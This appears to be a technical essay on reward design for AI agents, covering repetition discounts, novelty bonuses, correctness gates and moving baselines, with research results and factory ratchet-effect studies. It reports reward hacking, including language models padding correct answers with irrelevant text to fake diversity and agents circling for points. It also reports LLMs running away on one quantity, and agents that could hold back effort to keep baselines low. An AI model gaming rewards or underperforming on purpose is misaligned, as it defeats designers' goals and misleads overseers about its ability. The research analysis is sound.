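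Some goals gain value as the agent does more of the same kind of thing. A bridge, for example, is useless until the last span is in place. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, extend the framework to such cases. One of their objectives raises the number of visited states in a group to a power above 1. With a power of 2, the first state adds 1, the second 3 and the third 5. A discount would lower the reward for each further state when it should rise. Their method turns the problem into a sequence of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems, and its guarantees depend on how strongly the states affect one another's value.

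### Boredom as something people value

It is fairly easy to tell whether the goal loses value with repetition for maps and deliveries, but much harder for human life as a whole. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that boredom is part of what people value. Boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, but people now want new experiences for their own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

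On Yudkowsky's account, human boredom is selective. Nobody should get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. People want novelty somewhere between those two levels. He roughly equates novelty with having something left to learn, so playing one level of a video game forever is boring even if the colours change slightly each time.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored, even though it has to divide its time between exploring and using what it already knows. An agent that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them, but it would search less as the improvements got smaller. It would then use the best known method over and over without losing anything it cared about. Count-based exploration bonuses also fade as the agent learns. If variety is part of the goal, the reward for variety has to continue after the agent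 has nothing useful left to find out.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this describes people in general. One said that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and suggested that they seek novelty as a sign of status. Another mentioned people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. A third said that interest comes back, so strawberries eaten every six months may stay about as good as ever. That would fit a homeostatic reward, which recovers with time, better than a discount based on a permanent count.

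Yudkowsky has also argued that losing boredom alone could make the future worthless, because people might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over". In an essay in the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea that value is *fragile* and reconstructs the argument for it from extremal Goodhart. In this argument, a powerful optimiser searches so far beyond familiar options that the option scoring highest on a slightly wrong goal might be no better than a random one.

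Carlsmith does not consider this a proof, because it leaves open when and why a slightly wrong goal stops tracking the true one. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's point that removing boredom or consciousness is a rather specific kind of small change. A goal could be slightly wrong in many other ways, some of which may do little harm.

Boredom also complicates the argument, because some people, including several of Carlsmith's friends, think that endlessly repeating the best experience would be fine. If they still thought so on reflection, they would have values that Yudkowsky regards as disastrous. People might all come to agree if they thought about it long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and so far undefended assumption. A discount on repeated happiness would therefore fit only some people's values, and a designer could not settle who is right by measuring the agent's performance.

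The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that diminishing returns also affect how much value is lost by optimising a proxy. Suppose an agent can divide 100 hours between two equally important activities, and its proxy slightly overrates the first, giving 1.1 per hour for it and 1 for the second. The agent spends all 100 hours on the first. If the true value is the total number of hours, this loses nothing. If the true value is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the hours spent on each, the result is worth 10, which is 29 percent less than the 14.1 an even split would give.

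A matching discount almost removes that loss. If the reward is $1.1\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, the agent spends about 55 hours on the first activity and 45 on the second, and loses only about 0.1 percent. So when the goal itself loses value with repetition, a repetition discount can make a proxy much less sensitive to small errors in its weights. It can't make up for an activity the proxy leaves out, just as diminishing returns could not protect diversity and well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system.

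### Telling language models that more is worth less

Even when the reward correctly reflects a goal's diminishing value, an agent may not act accordingly. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised 2026) tested two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four text simulations, each with ten trials of 100 steps. After every step, the model received the new state and its reward.

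One simulation asked the model to keep a single quantity near a target despite random changes, and another asked it to do this for two quantities. In a third, the model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources. The instructions stated that each further unit of a resource would earn less the more of it the model had already collected. In the last one, the model harvested potatoes that grew back more slowly if few were left. The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, summarises the results:

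| Simulation | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two resources with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance them, mostly succeeded with it |
| Regrowing potatoes | Partly failed | Partly failed |

The failures usually began after a period of sensible behaviour. In one trial with two targets of 100 each, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then added to the second at almost every step and finished 227 above the target. In another trial, it increased its consumption by about 5 units at a time until it was taking 325 in one step, and ended 10,978 above the target. Pihlakas (2025) notes in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards had turned negative by then and the model ignored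 them.

In one trial with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing its harvest fairly evenly between two resources. From step 11 it put all 10 units into the first resource, and it ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a trial whose instructions included a hint that balancing was beneficial. If the reward were the sum of the square roots (the exact formula may differ), Haiku's final totals would earn 45.2, while an even split would earn 49.6. Ignoring diminishing returns would then have reduced the reward by only about 9 percent, whereas overshooting a target by a factor of 100 defeats the target's purpose.

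It is less clear how often the models failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate kinds of failure rather than give overall rates, and Pihlakas's plan for further work includes measuring the rate. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that some trials went well to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they began to maximise one quantity. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

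The tests also differ from training with a repetition discount. The models read about their rewards in the conversation, but the rewards did not change the models. Training on the same rewards would have adjusted an agent's policy each time it overshot. The results therefore show that an accurate description of the goal was not enough for these two models, but they don't show whether training on such a reward would have been enough.

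Pihlakas and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, which would account for trials in which they cycled pointlessly through the same few numbers. Earlier training may also have rewarded them for a simple sum of several qualities, so that doing very well on one could make up for neglecting another. If so, the researchers expect training with diminishing or homeostatic rewards to teach the models to keep a balance. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation, but that explanation would still have to account for the same models doing well with a single target.

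## Whether exploits run out and whether novelty can be faked

A repetition discount gives an agent a reason to stop using an exploit, but doesn't ensure that it switches to a genuine behaviour. Suppose an agent has ten rounds, and in each it can use either an exploit that scores 10 and is worth nothing to the designer or a genuine behaviour that scores 6 and is worth 6. Under a plain reward, it uses the exploit every time, and the designer gets 0. If the $n$th use of a behaviour instead earns $1/n$ of its score, the exploit earns 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 and 1.7 over its first six uses, and would earn 1.4 on the seventh. The genuine behaviour earns 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 over its first four. An agent that takes the ten largest rewards uses the exploit six times and the genuine behaviour four times, so the designer gets 24.

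The discount achieves less if the agent knows several exploits and each has its own count.

| Distinct exploits | Rounds spent on exploits | Rounds of genuine behaviour | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 to 9 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 or more | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ten exploits, the agent uses each of them once and collects 100, exactly what it would have earned under the plain reward.

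A longer run helps a little. Over many rounds, the agent spreads its time until the next use of every behaviour would earn about the same. With $m$ exploits, the genuine behaviour gets about $6/(6+10m)$ of the rounds, which is 37.5 percent with one exploit and under 6 percent with ten. If there are $k$ kinds of genuine behaviour, their combined share is $6k/(6k+10m)$. The share therefore depends on the number of exploits per genuine behaviour, which the discount doesn't change.

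An agent seldom knows all its options in advance. If it finds new high-scoring behaviours at random, and a share $q$ of them is genuine, it finds $(1-q)/q$ exploits on average before its first genuine one. That is one exploit if half of the behaviours are genuine, and 99 if 1% are. Lehman and Stanley defended novelty search by arguing that the simple behaviours run out. This argument is much more reassuring for a walled maze than for a program that writes text, because the program can always write something different.

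### What counts as a repeat

The number of exploits also depends on how the designer tells one behaviour from another. No two circuits of the CoastRunners lagoon follow exactly the same path, so a rule that compares exact paths would count every circuit as new and give it the full reward, even though the differences are trivial. A rule that counts every hit on a target as the same behaviour would reduce the reward for circling the lagoon, but it would also reduce the reward for targets a boat hits while making real progress towards the finish.

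The similarity rule is therefore a second proxy. It stands in for the designer's judgement of whether two results differ in a way that matters, and an agent can exploit the rule as well as the score.

For text, designers often use a separate network to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They must then choose how to measure variety from the embeddings. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a language model to recommend a city to visit and then asked it for 100 recommendations. When they rewarded only quality, 97 of the answers were Tokyo. When they added a bonus for the average distance between the embeddings of different answers, the model named four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the answers. A bonus based on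 the determinant of the table of similarities produced eleven cities, although Budapest still came up 45 times.

If the reward is the average distance between answers, the model can score higher by repeating two very different answers than by giving four distinct ones. Suppose each answer is an arrow of equal length, and the distance between two arrows is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Two identical arrows and two pointing the opposite way have an average distance of 1.33, while four arrows at right angles have an average distance of 1. The determinant instead measures the volume that the arrows span, which is 0 if any two are identical and 1 if all four are at right angles.

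*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity rules while training a model on mathematics problems. With a bonus for unusual four-word sequences, the model found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 68.2 percent of test problems, against 73.2 percent with a bonus for distance between embeddings. On single attempts, the results were closer, at 51.0 and 52.0 percent. The researchers attribute this pattern to the word-sequence bonus rewarding paraphrases of the same solution, which add little when a model gets many attempts.

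### Randomness that always looks new

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching television static. This is called the *noisy-television problem*. Counting repeats does not solve it if the program compares whole pictures. Even an 8×8 grid of black and white dots can show about $1.8\times10^{19}$ different pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice.

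*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves what several exploration rewards favour in a small example. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, it doesn't learn this at the start, but the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the odds of each colour, so it learns nothing from these responses. It can observe the alarm in either mode.

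Inspection is the better choice because it gives the agent strictly more information than playing. An agent that inspects can simulate everything it would have seen by playing, by drawing its own random colours, and it also learns whether the alarm will ever ring. An agent that plays cannot learn this from the alarm's silence so far, because the alarm might still ring later.

One of the rewards is $1/\sqrt n$ for the $n$th appearance of an observation, a count discount with every observation worth 1. The machine has four possible observations. An inspecting agent sees the same one almost every time, so its rewards shrink quickly. Because a playing agent can spread its observations over several counts, it could collect about 30 over 100 steps, while an inspecting agent would collect at most about 20. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises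 this reward skips inspection.

Policies that maximise a reward for surprising observations also skip it, as do policies that maximise *empowerment*, the agent's influence over what it will observe. In another small environment, the best policy for an agent rewarded for visiting states evenly was to go to a random, uninformative state and stay there.

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs can avoid this trap, because watching the display changes no beliefs about the alarm. One such reward is *information gain*, the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in. Another, the Brier reward, adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. Both favour inspection in any finite run and with any time discount below 1, but neither distinguishes between the two modes in an endless run without a time discount. An agent that waits will eventually observe any alarm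 that is going to ring, so its average uncertainty also shrinks to zero, and every policy earns the same 2 bits of information.

Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result for the undiscounted total. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total under both rewards.

A reward for changes in belief can also favour learning less, depending on how it measures those changes. In an example with four hidden bits, one option reveals all four at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. A reward that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, 1 for each bit, so the agent prefers the second. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second, because the gains from separate steps add up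 to the overall fall in uncertainty, much as the intermediate terms cancel under signed progress.

These results concern perfect maximisers in environments built to bring out the differences, so they do not show how often a learning agent would fall into the trap. Using information gain would also require the designer to list the possible worlds and give each a probability, which is hard outside small examples. Even real information may have little to do with the goal, as when a boat learns a great deal about the lagoon without finishing the race.

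### Padding as a substitute for new ideas

Chen and colleagues trained a language model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with a reward for a correct final answer and a bonus for differences among its answers to the same problem. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers differ without requiring a different solution. In one example, it worked out how many coins a girl had and then began an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

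The researchers then multiplied the bonus by the similarity between the answer and the question, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model switched to text that was only superficially related to the question. In one answer, it correctly added up a man's lunch breaks, then invented a problem about walking his dog.

The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response. With that change, the bonus raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9 to 91.2 percent. Accuracy on single attempts was about the same, at 76.3 percent with the bonus and 76.8 percent without it. Chen and colleagues give examples of the padding but don't report how often it occurred.

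*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mixing languages as another way to fake variety. A similarity measure may rate two answers in different languages as very different even if they make the same point. In some of the paper's experiments, answer quality fell unless the reward included a penalty for mixing languages.

### Rewarding only correct answers

A common safeguard is a *correctness gate*, which gives the novelty bonus only to answers that pass a check. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one on mathematics problems. When the bonus went to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became much longer and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The best version averaged 43.1 percent on mathematics tests,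 compared with 40.7 percent for a similar method without the bonus.

A gate based only on the final answer would not have blocked the padded GSM8K answers, because those answers were correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training. They did not report the cap's effect separately, so their comparison shows that the gate mattered but not that it would be enough without the cap.

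Their bonus can change which answers get the highest reward, because by their own formula the total bonus is proportional to the diversity of the finished answer. Their claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged therefore seems too strong. They base that claim on writing the bonus as a difference of potentials, as in the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. Subtracting the total bonus at the last step would restore the theorem's guarantee, but it would also remove the lasting incentive for varied answers.

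A gate can also remove the bonus when an agent needs it most. A robot that has never succeeded at a task can't earn a bonus that requires success. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) therefore rewards a simulated robot for reaching unfamiliar states before its first success. This encourages the robot to explore, but also to do useless new things, such as dropping an object or leaving its workspace.

### How large the bonus can be

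Yardımcı keeps the bonus small, so that on average an episode earns a tenth as much from novelty as from one success. A robot that gives up successes to pursue novelty then usually loses reward. But wandering can earn more when success is unlikely. If a success earns 1, wandering earns a novelty bonus of 0.1, and attempting the task earns no bonus, the robot earns more on average by wandering whenever its chance of success is below 10 percent.

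Keeping the bonus at that level also requires some care in setting the starting values of the running averages that the program uses to measure novelty. In a test on 900 stored episodes, the bonus settled at 0.08 to 0.09 times the reward for one success when Yardımcı set the starting values from the first batch of data. With default starting values, it averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times that reward.

The first pair of training runs, one with the bonus and one without, showed no gain on the tasks the robot could not do at the start. On ten tasks left out of training, the robot succeeded in 75 of 100 episodes with the bonus and 66 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only one run of each kind, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the method works.

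Hu, Jia and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus's size more directly in language models. They gave the bonus only for correct answers and varied its weight across four versions. All four also let the model restart hard problems from promising partial solutions.

| Weight of the novelty bonus | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
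| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The model did worse with a bonus weight of 5 than with no bonus, even though a wrong answer could never earn the bonus. The size of the bonus therefore still matters when there is a correctness gate. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect on an instruction-following task. A constant keeps their diversity bonus within bounds, and when they reduced that constant from 1 to 0.1, variety increased sharply but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

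### Comparing answers with a frozen model

A designer can also judge novelty against a frozen copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at carrying a line of reasoning through, but less likely to propose a hypothesis or abandon a failed approach. To preserve those habits, they gave a bonus to correct answers that the frozen copy was unlikely to write.

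An answer consists of thousands of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The novelty score $s$ is the average surprise of the 100 tokens that the frozen copy finds least likely. The bonus compares this score with those of the other correct answers to the same puzzle:

$$0.1\times\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores. The clip function limits the result to between −2 and 2, so the bonus can add or subtract at most 0.2.

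With the bonus, the model solved 36 percent of hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29 percent without it. It also proposed hypotheses and backtracked more often. At the point in training when its mathematics results were best, it was more accurate than without the bonus on two kinds of training puzzle and less accurate on the other two, including one where its accuracy was 46.0 percent, compared with 79.5 percent without the bonus.

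Maniparambil and colleagues froze the copy because a measure based on the current model would shift as the model learned. But a frozen copy doesn't learn, so a strange phrase stays surprising however often the model repeats it. Comparing each answer with other correct ones limits this problem, because a trick that every answer uses gives none of them an advantage. The experiment tested the bonus as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from freezing the copy.

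*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a frozen model to judge quality. For each question, a reward model scores five answers from the frozen model, and a new answer can earn a diversity bonus only if its score reaches

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s),$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest of the five scores, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how strict the gate is. The model answers each question in six numbered roles, and each answer earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five.

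When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original model gave about 18. A version trained on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when it answered in the numbered roles. Summing the quality and diversity rewards worked only when the weight on diversity was small, and then variety increased much less.

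The gate did not always protect quality. On one test of open-ended answers, a version that could reason before answering raised its diversity score from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. A mediocre answer may still pass because the threshold starts from the worst of five answers.

### When the checker itself is wrong

All of these safeguards depend on a trustworthy measure of success. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image generator when text-recognition software could read the requested words in its pictures. Standard training produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds, but the software could still read the words. A novelty bonus given only to images that passed this check would have rewarded a wide variety of bad pictures.

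He and colleagues compare the main reward's ranking of each image with the rankings from two other reward models. If the main reward ranks an image much higher than the others do, the training penalises the generator for moving away from a reference model. They found that applying this penalty to the most suspicious tenth or so of the images was enough to prevent the exploit. This works because the additional models provide information about quality that the original reward lacked, though all three could still miss the same flaw.

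The safeguards that make novelty hard to fake can also prevent a novelty bonus from displacing an exploit. In the example with an exploit worth 10 and a genuine behaviour worth 6, a bonus of 1 raises the genuine behaviour to only 7, so the agent stays with the exploit. The bonus would have to exceed 4 to change that choice, and a bonus that large would also greatly increase the reward for faking novelty.

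A repetition discount can make an agent abandon an exploit because it cuts the main reward when the agent repeats it. But the whole reward then depends on the rule for judging whether results are similar, and an agent that can make one exploit look like ten different ones can go back to exploiting in every round.

None of these experiments varied the number of exploits while keeping a repetition discount fixed. Researchers could do this fairly easily with a version of the gridworld boat race. They could give the agent one, three or ten places to collect points without making progress, apply the same discount each time, and compare the hidden scores for progress around the track. Similar tests with finer and coarser definitions of a repeat would show how much the results depend on the similarity rule.

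## When a good result today lowers tomorrow's pay

An agent can keep earning rewards under a repetition discount by faking novelty. Under a moving baseline, a far-sighted agent can also hold back effort to keep the standard low. Researchers studied this ratchet effect in factories long before anyone trained a program with rewards.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a worker from a tyre factory that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson described in 1931. Pieceworkers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the job would never pay more than $7 a day, and took care not to produce more than would earn them that amount. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) call cutting rates in this way *incentive ratcheting*. The ratchet effect is the workers' response to it.

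Soviet planners had the same problem with whole enterprises. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts that a factory that met its target got a higher one in later years. Martin Weitzman described the consequences in his 1976 paper *The new Soviet incentive model*. Enterprises were tempted to hold back output in the hope of a smaller quota. A factory with an easy target had reason not to beat it by a wide margin, and one with a very hard target might do better to miss it badly. The planners could not replace targets with pay for output, because other factories needed to know in advance what supplies they would get.

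A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target. The enterprise earned a set amount for each unit it promised and a smaller amount for each unit beyond the promise, and it lost a larger amount for each unit it fell short. With amounts of 1, 0.7 and 1.3, an enterprise that can make 100 units gets 100 for promising 100, but only 97 for promising 90 or 110. Within a plan, an enterprise therefore earned the most by promising what it could make, but a good record could still bring harder targets in the next plan. Weitzman thought the reform made the ratchet effect considerably weaker, because the planners meant to fix the figures for five years at a time.

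### What an extra unit is worth

Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models an enterprise that plans over many periods while a fixed rule sets its later targets based on its earlier performance. According to Charness and colleagues, the size of the effect in this model depends on how heavily the enterprise discounts the future.

The moving baseline is also a fixed rule, and some algebra gives its incentive exactly. Suppose an agent raises one result by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. It immediately earns 1 more. The baseline is then higher by $\alpha$ at the next attempt, by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ at the one after, and so on, and each increase comes out of the agent's reward. Over an infinite horizon with a time discount $\gamma$, the extra unit is worth

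$$w=1-\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1}=1-\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the weight is about 0.09. The agent earns 1 for the extra unit and later loses about 0.91 in discounted reward. The weight falls as the agent becomes more far-sighted and as the baseline catches up faster.

| Time discount | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
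|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Whether this changes the agent's behaviour depends on the cost of effort. Suppose a result of $e$ costs the agent $ce^2/2$, where $c$ is a constant. Another unit then costs $ce$. Under the plain reward, the agent stops where this cost equals 1, at $e=1/c$. Under the moving baseline, it stops at $e=w/c$, so with a weight of 0.09 it produces 9 percent as much.

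If effort does not reduce the reward, the ranking of policies does not change. Every result has the same weight $w$, so the agent's return is $w$ times its plain return, minus a constant that depends only on the starting baseline. Signed progress is the case $\alpha=1$, where $w=1-\gamma$.

For an AI agent, effort could be computing time, a penalty for each move, or time away from another task that earns its own reward. Effort causes the ratchet effect only if it is counted separately from the result that goes into the baseline, because effort counted within that result shrinks by the same factor as everything else.

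Effort can also lead an agent to choose an exploit. Suppose doing a job properly gives a result of 10 and the effort subtracts 3 from the reward, while a shortcut that is worthless to the designer gives 6 and its effort subtracts 0.5. Under the plain reward, the proper job is worth 7 and the shortcut 5.5. With results weighted at 0.09, the proper job is worth about −2.1 per attempt and the shortcut slightly more than zero, so the agent takes the shortcut. Here the moving baseline widens the gap between proxy and goal. If the exploit took more effort than the proper job, the same weighting could discourage it.

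### Saving the best for last

In a run with a known end and no time discount, a result $k$ steps before the end affects only $k$ later payments. Its weight is

$$1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1}=(1-\alpha)^k.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the last result counts in full toward the total reward, one 10 steps earlier counts for about 0.35, and one 50 steps earlier for about 0.005. The agent therefore gains by producing its best results last. The results 4, 6, 5, 6 and 9 gave a total reward of 14.25 under a moving baseline that started at 0 with $\alpha=0.5$. The total would be about 14.4 in ascending order and 9.3 in descending order, while the plain reward would total 30 in any order.

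All the weights are positive, so an agent that can do its best every time without giving anything up will still do so. The order of good and bad results matters when the agent can't always do its best, for instance because it has limited computing time to divide across the run.

A best-so-far reward does not encourage this kind of delay. The total reward is the final record minus the starting value, however the agent gets there, and a time discount makes early records worth more. But if every new record earns the same amount regardless of size, an agent that could jump straight to 9 earns more by getting there in small steps. The climbing robot in *APEX* had roughly this kind of reward, and its designers wanted the slow approach.

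### Planners who cannot commit

Under a moving baseline, the agent knows how its results will affect the standard. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) objected in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that real planners seldom commit to a rule for changing the standard, and instead revise the scheme as they see fit after seeing the results.

In their model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods. The firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner wants output without paying more than necessary for it. Once a firm shows that it is productive, the planner sets terms that leave it no profit in the second period. A productive firm can avoid this by producing only as much as an unproductive one would, though it gives up some profit in the first period.

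Let $\Delta$ be the profit that imitation costs now, and let $\delta$ be the discount on the second period. If the planner learns nothing from the first period, the productive firm's later profit is $\pi$. If the planner becomes sure that the firm is unproductive, it is the larger amount $\bar\pi$. There are three possible outcomes:

- If $\Delta\le\delta\pi$, both types of firm produce the same low output, which economists call *pooling*.
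- If $\Delta\ge\delta\bar\pi$, the productive firm produces more and reveals its type.
- For values of $\Delta$ in between, the productive firm imitates the other type some of the time.

A larger bonus per unit in the first period usually makes imitation more expensive. Freixas and colleagues show that when it does, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as in a one-off deal.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that situations without commitment are also very common inside organisations, because contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee. Their model allows productivity to take any value in a range, which makes pooling more prominent than with only two types.

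An AI designer who makes a task harder after seeing an agent succeed is in a similar position to this planner, even if the reward formula contains no baseline. The agent has a reason to hold back only if it cares about rewards that come after the change.

### Experiments with people

Charness and colleagues turned the two-period problem into a game about renting a food stand on a university campus. The 159 participants, students in France, played firms or talented workers, and a computer played the less talented workers, who were two-thirds of the workers. In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 for high output or 22.5 for low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's type, and then chose a rental fee for the second stage. In that stage, the worker could earn 70 if the fee was low but only 34 if it was high.

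Holding back therefore cost 12.5 at first but could save 36 later. Talented workers chose low output 4 percent of the time when the game had one stage and 61 percent of the time when it had two. Firms charged the high fee after 92 percent of high outputs and 12 percent of low ones. Four of the 14 talented workers always chose high output, apparently without realizing that it would probably lead to the high fee.

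The researchers then added competition.

| Market | Talented workers' low output in stage one | High fee after high output |
|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 61% | 92% |
| Two firms for each worker | 0% | 30% |
| Two workers for each firm | 12% | 94% |

When two firms were bidding, a worker who had revealed talent could refuse the high fee and nearly always had a cheaper offer to take. Workers had less to gain from holding back when there were two of them for each firm, because it did not guarantee that they would be hired again. The ratchet effect nearly disappeared in both markets, but in the second one talented workers still paid a higher fee after doing well.

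Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most players revealed their ability, and the players in charge often failed to take advantage of it. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and planners. The players moved towards pooling only gradually and never completely. Raising the stakes fivefold made them more strategic at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students.

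Other experiments asked people to choose an output from a list, but Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had people do real work. Participants stuffed envelopes for two 10-minute periods at 20 cents per envelope. In some versions, the rate fell to 10 cents in the second period if first-period output was too high. The fastest workers could expect to earn $18.40 if they stopped at 29 envelopes in the first period, compared with $17.10 if they worked as fast as they could.

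| What lowered the second-period rate | Average first-period output | Workers who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 24% |
| The worker made more than 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| At least four of a group of seven made more than 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after a three-minute talk | 31.7 | 53% |

An employer who saw only the output under the individual rule would have underestimated what these workers could do by about 15 percent. Workers who held back were also less productive in the second period, probably in part because they had practiced less. The group rule largely removed the ratchet effect because each worker could leave it to others to hold back, but talking beforehand helped the workers coordinate on holding back.

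Some evidence also comes from an actual workplace. Bellemare and Shearer (2015) studied a tree-planting firm where low output in a trial period could lead to a higher piece rate. Workers planted less during the trial, but the drop was smaller when they had less time left to benefit from the higher rate.

All this evidence comes from people. Dubey and colleagues and Fu and colleagues trained AI agents with rewards that resemble a moving baseline, but neither group tested whether the agents held back effort to keep the baseline low. A direct test could penalize an agent separately for effort, vary $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and check whether its output falls as the formula predicts.

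### Baselines inside training algorithms

Many AI training methods already subtract a moving baseline, but this does not create a ratchet effect by itself. In *policy-gradient* training, the program tries an action and then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(G-B)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing that action, and $B$ is the baseline, usually an estimate of the average return. If $B$ does not depend on the chosen action, its average contribution is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

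$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,B\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=B\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0.$$

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions with returns of 10 and 6. In a simple version of this method without a baseline, trying the first action raises its score by 5, and trying the second lowers the first action's score by 3, for an average gain of 1. With a baseline of 8, the first action's score rises by 1 whichever action the agent tries, so the average gain is the same but the individual steps are steadier.

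A moving-baseline reward has the baseline built in, so the return $G$ includes the later deductions that a good result causes, and training counts them against the action that produced the result. The algorithm subtracts a training baseline only after adding up $G$. A good result may raise that baseline for later updates, but this does not reduce the return of the action that produced it.

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual baseline as "a moving bar". They prove that for simple choice problems with one best option, training eventually reaches the same policy with or without the baseline. The baseline can still affect how well an agent learns in a limited time. When they trained agents on many levels of 16 video games, giving each training environment its own baseline, instead of a shared one, raised the overall score on unseen levels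 by 40.8 percent.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to hold the standard constant. An extra unit then keeps its full value, but so does a repeated result, so an exploit that beats the standard once can continue to earn the same reward.

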